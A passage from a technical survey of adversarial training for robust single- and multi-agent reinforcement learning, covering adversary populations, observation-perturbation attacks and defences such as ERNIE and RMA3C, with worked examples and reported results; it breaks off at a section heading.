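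Both players see the full state of the simulation. The adversary pushes on points that Pinto and colleagues chose in advance, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or the torso and both feet of a two-legged "half-cheetah". Its budget is a cap on the size of the force. Training then goes as follows:

1. Give both policies random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary, run a batch of episodes and update the robot's policy to raise the return. Do this a set number of times.
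3. Freeze the robot's policy, run new episodes and update the adversary to lower the return, again a set number of times.
4. Go back to step 2.

Because one side is always frozen, each half of the loop is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The adversary's learned behaviour can be subtle. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary pushes a tilting pole further over. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go even faster to stay underneath. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

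Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 without. In undisturbed tests, the best half-cheetah policy scored 5,444 with adversarial training and 5,093 without, and the best policy for a two-legged walker scored 5,854 with it and 5,418 without. The hopper and a swimming robot scored about the same either way. Policies trained with an adversary also kept more of their reward when the robot's mass or the friction changed.

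In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020), the adversary adds its own command to the robot's. The simulator enforces the adversary's budget by clipping its command to between −0.25 and 0.25, and separately clips the robot's to between −1 and 1. If it clipped only their sum, the robot could cancel part of the attack by always commanding the maximum.

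The same loop works for a team, with a multi-agent algorithm such as MAPPO in step 2. Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Scalable Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in IsaacLab*, used it for contests between simulated teams of four-legged robots and wheeled rovers. They also tried updating both teams at once instead of alternating. Both methods produced effective play, but alternating generally gave steadier learning curves.

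They gave each team its own critic. A critic shared by both teams would predict the average of $r$ and $-r$, which is zero in every state. Peterson and colleagues argue that this leaves the policies with no learning signal. That seems too strong, because subtracting zero from a return leaves the return, which the policies can still learn from. But such a critic would not help distinguish a good action from a lucky one.

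### When the adversary is too strong

A policy learns from the difference between better and worse outcomes. Suppose an adversary at the junction could turn every vehicle's Stop into Go. The vehicles would crash whatever the team chose, so every action would look equally bad and the update would have no basis for favouring any of them. Pinto and colleagues warn of this extreme, and add that very large forces make learning unstable well before that point. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) also points out that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller.

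Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show how little it takes. Their example has one number $x$, the distance from a target, which a controller tries to keep near zero with a command $u$ while an adversary pushes with $w$:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t$$

Both sides react in proportion to the error, with $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$, so

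$$x_{t+1} = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,x_t$$

The error dies out if the bracket is between −1 and 1. With no adversary, a controller with $K = -4.6$ gives a bracket of 0.63, which looks safe. But when the adversary trained against this frozen controller, its updates kept raising $L$. Once $L$ passes about 2.47, the bracket exceeds 1, the error grows without limit and training cannot continue. The equilibrium controller, with $K$ at about −5.5, reacts only slightly more strongly.

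A better initialisation does not always keep the system stable. With $K = -6.6$, the controller withstands the worst adversary, whose training settles at $L = -2.56$. But when Zhang and colleagues froze that adversary and trained the controller for a long time, the system became unstable again. This happens because the cost function penalises the adversary for the force it uses, and that penalty lowers the controller's cost. A frozen adversary pushes harder as the error grows, so the controller can lower its own cost by letting the error grow, which increases the adversary's penalty. An adversary that was still training would soon learn to avoid the penalty.

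### Going round in circles

A small game shows what happens when each side trains only against the other's latest policy. A runner goes left or right and a blocker covers one side. The runner scores 1 if unblocked and 0 if blocked. Both start on the left, and each learns the best reply to the other's current choice:

| Phase | Runner | Blocker | Runner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | Left | 0 |
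| Runner trains | Right | Left | 1 |
| Blocker trains | Right | Right | 0 |
| Runner trains | Left | Right | 1 |
| Blocker trains | Left | Left | 0 |

After four phases, both players are back where they began, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The runner has twice learned a perfect response and twice lost it. Whenever training stops, the runner is left picking one side every time, so a new blocker can hold it to 0.

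If the runner instead goes left with probability $p$, a blocker that knows $p$ covers the more likely side, and the runner's average payoff is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This payoff is largest at $p = 0.5$, so choosing each side with equal probability guarantees the runner an average of 0.5 against any blocker.

Smaller learning steps don't stop the cycling. Suppose the runner goes left with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + x$ and the blocker covers the left with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + y$. The runner's expected score is then $\tfrac{1}{2} - 2xy$. The runner moves $x$ in the direction of $-y$ and the blocker moves $y$ in the direction of $x$, so $(x, y)$ circles the solution at $x = y = 0$ without settling there.

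Neural-network policies have the same problem in a less regular form. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that overfit to the most recent adversary, forget earlier ones and oscillate. But training becomes unstable if the adversary changes too fast, so designers tune how many updates each side gets per round. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) compares two common choices, one and three adversary updates per agent update. In the left-or-right game, changing this ratio would affect only how fast the two sides chase each other.

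### Learning the answer to one trick

Even when training converges, the agent may have learned very little. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that walks east while an adversary applies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on north wind, the robot learns to lean north. It may then fall when the wind stops, and a south wind would be even more likely to topple it.

An adversary that uses the standard random policy for continuous actions doesn't produce a strong wind that lasts all episode from a direction the robot can't know in advance. The policy draws a new action from a bell curve at every step. If the curve is narrow, the wind is predictable, and if it is wide, the gusts cancel out over an episode.

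Retraining against one attack can also hurt performance when there is no attack. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining raised a StarCraft team's win rate under the attack from 0 to 0.8 but cut its win rate without the attack from 0.95 to 0.35.

### Populations of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues propose a remedy, robustness via adversary populations (RAP), which trains one agent against several adversaries initialised with different random weights. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks one adversary at random to play the whole episode. After a batch of episodes, it updates the agent on all of them and each adversary on the ones it played. If the agent learns to lean north, any adversary that pushes it from the south earns more reward, so the adversaries tend to diversify without an explicit reward for variety.

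The first check for overfitting was to swap opponents between training runs. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against it but very poorly against adversaries from other runs with the same budget. Agents trained against three adversaries performed well against all of them. This result doesn't by itself show that using three adversaries reduces overfitting, since adversaries that share the training episodes might be weaker.

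The main comparison therefore used physics that none of the adversaries could produce directly. Each of eight held-out tests gave some parts of the robot's body high friction and others low. The table shows the average reward over ten training runs, with the same number of simulated steps for every method:

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
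| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Populations of adversaries clearly beat a single adversary on the hopper and half-cheetah and made almost no difference on the four-legged ant. The single adversary helped in these tests, but on the separate set of masses and frictions used for tuning, the hopper trained against it scored slightly lower than with ordinary training (1,094 against 1,182). Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues got better results from one adversary because they chose carefully where it could push.

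Domain randomisation did best on two of the three robots, helped by training on the same mass and friction ranges that were used for tuning. It collapsed on the half-cheetah because it was trained with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times the normal value. The policy became good at handling low friction but earned less reward elsewhere. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation was the most robust method on that robot too. Adversary populations don't need such a range, but they need a force limit.

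The averages also obscure how much the hopper's scores varied with three adversaries. It scored between 2,080 and 2,240 in five of the eight tests but only about 600 in the other three. With domain randomisation, it scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight. Adversarial training is meant to improve worst-case performance, but its worst scores here were far lower than those of domain randomisation, presumably because its adversaries could not imitate the conditions in those three tests.

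On the hopper, held-out performance rose with the number of adversaries up to three and then roughly declined, perhaps because each adversary had fewer episodes to learn from. *DiffFP* (2025) describes the same limits in population methods generally: they need more computation, bring diminishing returns, and add opponents that are only half-trained. It is also unclear why populations help. They may approximate the random mix needed in the left-or-right game, or they may just raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong. Giving a single adversary a random number at the start of each episode would help to separate these explanations, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not run that test.

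These robots were all single agents. *StarCraft+* (2025) reports that StarCraft teams played better against the game's built-in program after training against more diverse opponents, controlled by several learning algorithms.

### Leagues that keep past opponents

A population can also include opponents from earlier in training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) explains how this counters cycling. In fictitious self-play, the agent trains against an even mixture of all previous policies, so forgetting how to beat an old opponent immediately lowers its reward. In the left-or-right game, each player would respond to how often the other had gone each way so far. Their choices would keep switching, but the long-run frequencies would approach one half. The runner should therefore keep the average of all the policies it has played, because the latest one alone is still easy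 to block. Schott and colleagues describe a neural version that trains a second network to imitate the adversary's past choices, then mixes that network's actions with those of the latest adversary.

An even mixture wastes many episodes on old opponents that the agent beats easily. Prioritised fictitious self-play, which the AlphaStar system used for StarCraft, picks a frozen opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with probability

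$$\frac{f\big(P[A \text{ beats } B]\big)}{\sum_{C} f\big(P[A \text{ beats } C]\big)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole league. Suppose the agent beats three past opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With $f(x) = 1 - x$, it meets them in about 7%, 33% and 60% of episodes, which concentrates practice on the hardest. With $f(x) = x(1-x)$, the shares are 21%, 58% and 21%, which favours opponents of similar strength. The second choice might suit a team that is still losing nearly everything, because it can learn little from an opponent it never beats.

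### Budgets that follow the team's success

According to Schott and colleagues, most designers choose the perturbation budget by training at several fixed strengths and keeping the best. This takes a lot of compute, and a strength that suits a finished policy may be too great for a new one. Adjusting the budget during training avoids both problems. The method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) strengthens the attack when the agent is doing well and weakens it when performance drops. Automatic domain randomisation widens its ranges by much the same logic.

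The schedule can also control how often the adversary acts, with rare attacks early on and frequent ones later. Schott and colleagues suggest alternating attacked and undisturbed periods so that the agent does not forget normal conditions. Other methods penalise the adversary for large perturbations. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) instead rewards both sides for keeping their actions random, which stops the adversary from always choosing the most damaging one. Peterson and colleagues trained their robots first to walk to a point, then to push a block out of a ring, and only then to face another team in the ring.

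A limit on size is little use when the adversary is a teammate, since a vehicle that parks across the junction defeats the team without doing anything extreme. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) changes the adversary's reward instead. One of its methods trains an additional partner, the antagonist, to do as well as possible alongside the adversary. The adversary's reward is then the antagonist's score minus the score of the agent under test:

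$$U(\text{adversary}, \text{antagonist}) - U(\text{adversary}, \text{agent})$$

The adversary gains only from behaviour that a better partner could have handled, so it gains nothing by blocking the junction, which makes both partners fail equally. Its behaviour must also be a best response to some possible partner, which rules out pure sabotage. This restriction helps train coordination, but a team that expects real saboteurs would still need to train against some.

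### What the convergence proofs cover

The strongest results for teams concern adversarial team Markov games, in which several agents with a shared reward face a single adversary. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) proves that a version of the alternating loop finds an approximate equilibrium. In each round, every team member takes one small step to improve its own policy, then the adversary switches to its best response. A final calculation finds the adversary's equilibrium policy. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the required precision and the *sum* of the players' action counts. A team of ten agents with two actions each adds only 20 to that sum, although it has 1,024 joint actions.

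The final calculation requires full knowledge of the rewards and dynamics. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes this requirement with an algorithm that learns from sampled episodes, provided the players take turns updating their policies.

Even under these conditions, the guarantee is weaker for a team than for one agent. At an equilibrium, no member can gain by changing its policy alone, but two members might do better by changing together. Suppose two vehicles must choose the same route, and they earn a reward of 1 on route A and 2 on route B. If both take A, neither gains by switching alone, so they are at an equilibrium that earns half the reward of route B. The proofs therefore do not guarantee the team policy with the best worst-case reward.

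Both proofs assume a finite number of states, which every player observes, and a separately adjustable probability for each action in each state. A team of neural networks meets none of these conditions. Positions and speeds are continuous, each agent sees only part of the state, and a network uses the same weights in every state, so improving its choice in one can worsen its choice in another. The adversary's "best response" is also only the policy that a few updates can find. According to the 2024 paper, finding even an equilibrium-like point is computationally intractable for general problems in which neither side's objective has a structure that makes it easy to optimise.

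For linear continuous control, Zhang and colleagues prove that their loop converges if the controller takes one small step at a time, the adversary trains to its optimum after each step, and the initial controller already withstands the worst adversary. To find such a starting controller, they adjust one until it no longer amplifies disturbances beyond a set limit. This adjustment repaired the failing controller with $K = -4.6$, after which even single alternating updates reached the equilibrium. For a driving system, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves convergence in an idealised game where the adversary must stay close to a reference model of traffic. The instability remains in practice, and *UACER* (2025) lists it as a problem of the alternating procedure.

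Without a guarantee, the designer has to train new adversaries against the finished policy and see whether any succeed. A handful is not enough, because attack settings that beat one defence often fail against another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports this finding and tests each agent against 2,328 attackers of three types, where some earlier work had used as few as 30. In one comparison, an agent that some attackers defeated completely had a higher mean and median return than one that never failed catastrophically.

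## Adversaries that corrupt what the agents observe

An adversary can falsify the readings that the agents use to choose their actions, without pushing on a robot, altering its commands or changing its surroundings.

Small errors in what agents observe are dangerous when they make agents disagree about who should do what. Suppose two cars are 1.00 m and 1.05 m from a junction, and both follow the rule that the nearer car goes first. An attacker changes the second car's reading of its own distance to 0.95 m, an error of 0.1 m. The second car goes because 0.95 is less than 1.00. The first car has correct readings, so it goes too, and they collide. If both cars had received the same false figure, the first would have waited and the second would have crossed safely, though in the wrong order. If one car had been 5 m behind the other, the error would not have changed which car went first.

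*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack, Misalign, that makes agents perceive the same surroundings differently. The attacker needs only the agents' observations, which it uses to learn how one agent's view relates to another's. In two StarCraft battles, Misalign was nearly as effective as an attack with full access to the team's networks. It works less well when each agent sees only a small area, because the agents' views then have little in common.

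### The state-adversarial game

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, model the problem as a state-adversarial Markov game, in which every agent $i$ has its own adversary $\nu_i$. Each step goes as follows:

1. Every adversary receives the true state $s_t$ and picks a false state $\tilde{s}^i_t$ to show its agent.
2. Every agent chooses an action from what it was shown, using $\pi_i(a^i_t \mid \tilde{s}^i_t)$.
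3. The reward and the next state follow from the agents' actions and the *true* state.

The perturbation budget limits how far a false state can be from the true one. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, no number in the state may change by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\|\tilde{s}^i_t - s_t\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

The adversaries respond to the team's policy, so the most harmful errors for one policy may be harmless for another.

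### Finding the perturbation

The simplest attack is random noise. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as a baseline, drawing each error uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

A stronger attack uses the gradient of the policy network, which gives the direction in which each input would have to move to make the preferred action $a^*$ less likely. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the full budget in that direction:

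$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{o}\, \ell(\pi(\cdot \mid o), a^*)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ grows as the probability of $a^*$ falls. The attack's advantage over random noise comes from the number of inputs. Suppose a policy's preference for Stop is a weighted sum of 100 readings, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Random errors mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 0.06, whereas errors of size $\epsilon$ that all push the sum the same way shift it by 1. Projected gradient descent refines the attack by taking several smaller steps and returning to the permitted range after each one.

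Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, point out that such an attack is untargeted, so it moves the agent away from its best action but not necessarily towards the one that harms the team most. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can look for errors that cause lasting harm, but this is difficult because it has to choose an error for every input at every step.

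An adversary that corrupts observations is easier to train when it is split into two parts. One part, the director, learns which harmful action the agent should take, and a gradient method then finds an observation error that induces that action. Li and colleagues note that actions often have fewer dimensions than states, so the director has less to learn. The attacker in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) also learns which agent to mislead as the situation changes.

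### One misled agent out of five

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues demonstrated an early two-step attack on a cooperative team of five QMIX agents. Before the attack, the team won 98.9% of its battles on a SMAC map with equal sides. Falsifying a single agent's observations reduced the team's win rate to 0% and its average reward from 20 to 9.4.

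In the first step, the attacker learned which actions by the victim would harm the team most while the other four agents kept their policies. The victim hid until its team was nearly defeated, then walked towards the enemy and died. In the second step, the attacker changed the victim's inputs two at a time until the victim's own network selected the desired action. Some actions were hard to induce because the network assigned them much lower values than its highest-valued action. The researchers therefore penalised the attacker for choosing such actions, which reduced the average size of the perturbation and slightly increased the damage.

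The damage depended on which action the victim took. A single untargeted gradient step left the team with a win rate of 28.7%, but making the victim act at random reduced it to 3.4%. A team of five that loses one useful fighter in an even battle will usually lose, so much of the damage in the headline result may not involve any failure of coordination among the other four.

The attack could also change individual inputs a lot. The victim had 96 inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.3 on average. That would be less than 0.09 per input if spread evenly, but the attack concentrated on a few inputs. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* gives clearer evidence of lost coordination. In its tests, agents with falsified observations behaved fairly normally as individuals but failed to cooperate.

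### Why there may be no best policy

Without an adversary, a fully observed team with finitely many states and actions has a joint policy that is best from every starting state. Han and colleagues use a game with two agents, two actions and two states to prove that such a policy may not exist when adversaries falsify the state the agents observe.

In state 1, the team earns 1 if the agents choose the same action. In state 2, it earns 1 if they choose different actions. Matching actions move the game to the other state, and different actions leave it where it is. The discount factor is 0.99, so a team that earns 1 at every step has a total of 100. The adversaries can show either agent either state. The table gives the worst-case return:

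| Joint policy | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match when shown state 1, differ when shown state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each agent flips a coin | 50 | 50 |

The first policy would earn 100 from either state if the agents observed the true state, but it fails when the adversaries swap the two states. The other three policies ignore the observations, so the adversaries cannot affect them. To guarantee 100 from state 2, the agents have to choose different actions whatever the adversaries show them, and then they earn nothing in state 1. So no policy is best from both states.

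The same conflict can rule out a Nash equilibrium. Each state on its own has an equilibrium, but the policies that suit one state can clash with those that suit another. *RoMFAC* (2022) also concludes that an equilibrium may not exist.

He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, prove that an equilibrium does exist under certain conditions, and give a learning algorithm that converges to one. They prefer an equilibrium to a worst-case objective because it also covers agents with different rewards. According to Han and colleagues, the proof requires each adversary to map different true states to different false ones. A real attacker may violate this condition, since making two states look identical is an obvious way to confuse the agents.

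With finitely many states and actions, Han and colleagues guarantee something weaker that needs no such condition. There is always a policy that maximises the worst-case return averaged over the starting states:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\min_\nu V_{\pi,\nu}(s_0)\Big]$$

If the game always starts in state 2, "always differ" is the best policy. If both starting states are equally likely, the last three policies in the table tie at 50.

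These results concern policies that use only the current observation. He et al. suggest that memory could help. If a car moving at 1 m/s measured a distance of 1.15 m a tenth of a second ago, it should now measure 1.05 m, so a reading of 0.95 m is suspicious. But if the attacker had also subtracted 0.1 m from every earlier reading, the sequence would look normal.

### Training with an adversary for every agent

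Han and colleagues' method, RMA3C, trains an adversary network alongside each agent's policy to find policies with a high worst-case average. The adversary and the policy take opposing gradient steps, guided by a critic that receives the true state.

The tests used simple two-dimensional games. The table shows average reward in cooperative navigation, where three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. MADDPG is an older method that trains each agent with a centralised critic, and M3DDPG is a version of it that trains each agent against worst-case actions by the others.

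| Method | No perturbation | Random noise | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −389 | −488 | −538 |
| M3DDPG | −391 | −479 | −516 |
| MAPPO | −382 | −524 | −572 |
| RMA3C | – | −390 | −401 |

RMA3C's reward under attack was close to the other methods' reward with accurate observations. The largest improvement that Han and colleagues report against the trained adversary was in another game, where RMA3C's reward was 54% higher than that of MAPPO, the weakest of the other methods, and 29% higher than that of the strongest.

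The comparison has no undisturbed score for RMA3C, so it is unclear how much nominal performance the method loses. The adversary in the last column came from RMA3C's own training, and a new one trained against the finished policy might do more damage. Random noise lowered MAPPO's score about three quarters as much as the RMA3C adversary did, which suggests that the adversary was not especially well suited to attacking other methods' policies.

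### Penalising abrupt changes in the policy

A designer can also make the policy less sensitive to its inputs, without training a separate adversary network. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, do this with a method called ERNIE. For agent $k$ with observation $o_k$, it measures the largest change in the policy's output that a permitted error can cause:

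$$R(o_k;\theta_k) = \max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} D\big(\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k+\delta),\, \pi_{\theta_k}(o_k)\big)$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. For policies that output action probabilities, it is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training then minimises the usual loss $\mathcal{L}$ plus a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[R(o_k;\theta_k)\big]$$

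A larger $\lambda$ favours stability over reward. The algorithm approximates the worst $\delta$ with a few gradient steps, then updates the policy.

Bukharin and colleagues found this training unstable when they treated the perturbation as fixed during the policy's update. They therefore make the policy the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which the leader moves first and anticipates the other player's reply. The policy's gradient then includes a term for how the worst perturbation changes with the policy.

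The argument for the penalty rests on smoothness. A policy is $L$-smooth if its action probabilities change by at most $L$ times the change in its input. If every reward is between −1 and 1 and every error is at most $\epsilon$, the loss in value satisfies

$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s)| \leq \frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the same policy acting on false observations. At each step, the errors change the action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$. These changes accumulate, so after $t$ steps the probabilities of being in different states may be off by up to $tL\epsilon$, and adding up the discounted effects gives the squared term in the denominator.

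The bound supports the general idea, but it is weak as a numerical guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it allows a loss of 200, which is no restriction because every value is between −100 and 100. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 10, $L\epsilon$ would have to be 0.0005 or less. For a team, $L$ describes the joint policy, and with ten equally sensitive agents it can be ten times as large as for one.

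Smoothness can also reduce performance. Bukharin and colleagues prove that if rewards and dynamics change gradually with the state, some smooth policy is close to optimal, but the closer to optimal the policy must be, the less smoothness their bound allows. At the junction, the outcome changes abruptly because a tiny difference in behaviour separates a crossing from a crash. A very smooth policy could not switch from Stop to Go between 1.05 m and 0.95 m. If both cars instead went with a probability of one half near a tie, they would both go a quarter of the time.

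A safety margin would work better here. If each car goes only when it appears to be ahead by more than 0.1 m, an error of up to 0.1 m in each car's own distance can never cause both to go. If neither car appears to be that far ahead, both will wait, so they need another rule that does not depend on the readings, such as giving one road priority.

The main test of ERNIE used four traffic lights that learned to reduce total travel time on a two-by-two grid of junctions. Bukharin and colleagues compared it with QCOMBO, the method it was built on, and with a version that replaced the worst-case error with Gaussian noise. ERNIE's reward stayed more stable when they added observation noise or changed the cars' speeds, the traffic flow or the road network. The Gaussian version did well with Gaussian noise but poorly with different speeds. The best of each method's ten training runs scored about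 the same, and ERNIE's advantage came from having fewer bad runs. In the two-dimensional games, ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG at every noise level, so it probably lost little nominal performance.

StarCraft is a less informative test of this kind of defence. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ERNIE's average win rate ranged from 76.6% to 97.5% across three test conditions. But on many SMAC maps, a policy can do well knowing only how much time has passed. A team can therefore become robust on those maps by relying less on its observations, as the agents in the two-state game did, but doing so would be dangerous at a junction with unpredictable traffic.

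### An adversary that varies its errors

A team can overfit to one pattern of false observations. For example, if the adversary always makes a car's distance readings 0.1 m too short, the car can learn to add 0.1 m to every reading, including accurate ones.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces adversarial training with a stochastic adversary (ATSA) to try to prevent this. The adversary has two parts, which train alongside the team. The stochastic director chooses how the agents' actions should change, and the generator produces false observations to cause that change. An additional loss term measures the gap between the change the director chose and the one the generator caused.

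The director differs from earlier ones in its reward, which has the general form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\nu(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the director's policy, which is highest when it chooses all its options equally often, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to this entropy. If two changes harm the team equally, the director does best by using both, so the team cannot rely on a single correction. This gives one adversary the variety that a population of adversaries is meant to provide. However, the director will sometimes choose a less harmful change, and if $\alpha$ is too large, the attack becomes close to random noise.

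Zhou and colleagues prove that the director converges to the best policy for this objective. They report that, in StarCraft battles and simulated driving, ATSA was more robust than earlier methods to several kinds of false observation and still performed very well when observations were not corrupted. Robust training can take longer than ordinary training. Guo and colleagues adapted four earlier defences to QMIX and trained their robust teams for 405,000 steps, compared with 205,000 for their ordinary ones.

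### Robots that read false obstacles

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing. Four simulated robots must reach separate goals on an 8×8 grid within 64 steps. They share one policy trained with PPO, the algorithm that MAPPO extends to teams. Each robot observes a 5×5 window as 75 binary values that mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can make an empty cell read 0.2 or an obstacle read 0.8.

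The first recipe, Adv-PPO, changes training in four ways:

- About 30% of the training observations contain errors computed by a gradient attack on a frozen copy of the original policy. When the attack instead followed the current policy, that policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.
- A penalty like ERNIE's limits the largest change in action probabilities within the budget. It is switched off at first, so that the robots can learn the task, and then grows.
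- A cheaper penalty does the same for random errors.
- Ahmed keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack on a separate set of maps, where the usual choice would be the one with the highest undisturbed reward.

The second recipe adds a term called MACER, which comes from randomised smoothing. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an observation several times and counts how often the policy picks each action. If the most frequent action has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, a policy that took the majority choice would provably keep the same action for any error smaller than

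$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of the error is its ordinary Euclidean length. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, $R$ is about 0.13. Ahmed's training penalises anything below 0.2.

The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their goals. The attacks comprise 21 settings, including gradient attacks and random sensor faults:

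| Training | No attack | Average under attack | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| MACER applied afterwards | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 |

In the last row, Ahmed trained a new policy to imitate the finished Adv-PPO policy while maximising $R$. The new policy achieved the largest $R$ in the table, but it reached situations that the original had never visited, where it had no examples to imitate. The guarantee also does not apply to the policies as deployed, which choose an action without adding noise or counting votes. Adding the voting step lowered the success rate without disturbances to about 65%.

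Both recipes barely reduce nominal performance, but this is easier to achieve here than at the junction because true inputs are always 0 or 1, so an error of 0.2 can never make an empty cell look like an obstacle. Rounding every input would completely undo such an attack, but Ahmed rules out preprocessing to test training alone. In the two-car example, 0.95 m and 1.05 m are both plausible true distances that call for different actions, and no training method can recover a distinction that the attacker has erased from the readings.

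The gain also depends heavily on the attack. Most of the table's improvement in the worst setting arises because the original policy collapses under a single gradient step of size 0.2. Ahmed ran a ten-step attack from five random starting points and kept the lowest success rate. At the same budget of 0.2, the original policy still reached 72.5%, compared with 82.5% for the second recipe. At a budget of 0.3, the figures were 42.5% and 75.8%.

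Oddly, the more thorough attack did much less damage to the original policy, perhaps because both attacks only try to change each robot's preferred action, and some changes block the team far more than others. An adversary trained to stop the robots from reaching their goals could search directly for the changes that block the team most, but Ahmed did not test one. The results also come from one small grid size and four robots, and all three runs of the second recipe started from the same Adv-PPO policy.

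## Adversaries that override teammates' actions

A vehicle at the junction can read its sensors correctly, choose Stop, and still drive off because a fault or an intruder has changed the command. Its teammates must then respond to an action that its policy did not choose. An adversary that overrides actions searches for the changes that most reduce the team's performance.

### The same problem with altered dynamics

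Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, define a setting in which the adversary can replace at most $K$ actions per episode. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agents choose a joint action $a$ from their own histories.
2. The adversary, which knows the state $s$, the joint action and the number $k$ of replacements it has left, outputs a joint action $\hat a$. It may differ from $a$ only while $k$ is above zero.
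3. The next state and the reward follow from $\hat a$.

Over the whole episode, the replacements have to satisfy

$$\sum_t \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\hat a^i_t \neq a^i_t\right] \leq K$$

If the adversary $\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is fixed and deterministic, this is an ordinary Dec-POMDP with different dynamics. The new state is the pair $(s, k)$, and the replacement moves inside the transition probabilities:

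$$\tilde P(s', k' \mid s, k, a) = P\big(s' \mid s,\, \pi_{\mathrm{adv}}(s, a, k)\big)$$

where $k'$ is what remains of the budget. For example, an adversary that turns a vehicle's Stop into Go whenever another vehicle is crossing creates a junction where brakes fail at exactly those moments. Yuan and colleagues prove that the best policy for the new problem is also the best policy against that adversary, so QMIX can train on it without modification. The agents' observations stay the same and do not include $k$, so the team cannot tell whether the attacks are over.

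Conversely, if the team's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which its reward is the negative of the team's. The best team policy against one adversary may fail against another, so the team's robustness depends heavily on which attacks it meets in training.

### Small changes to everyone else's actions

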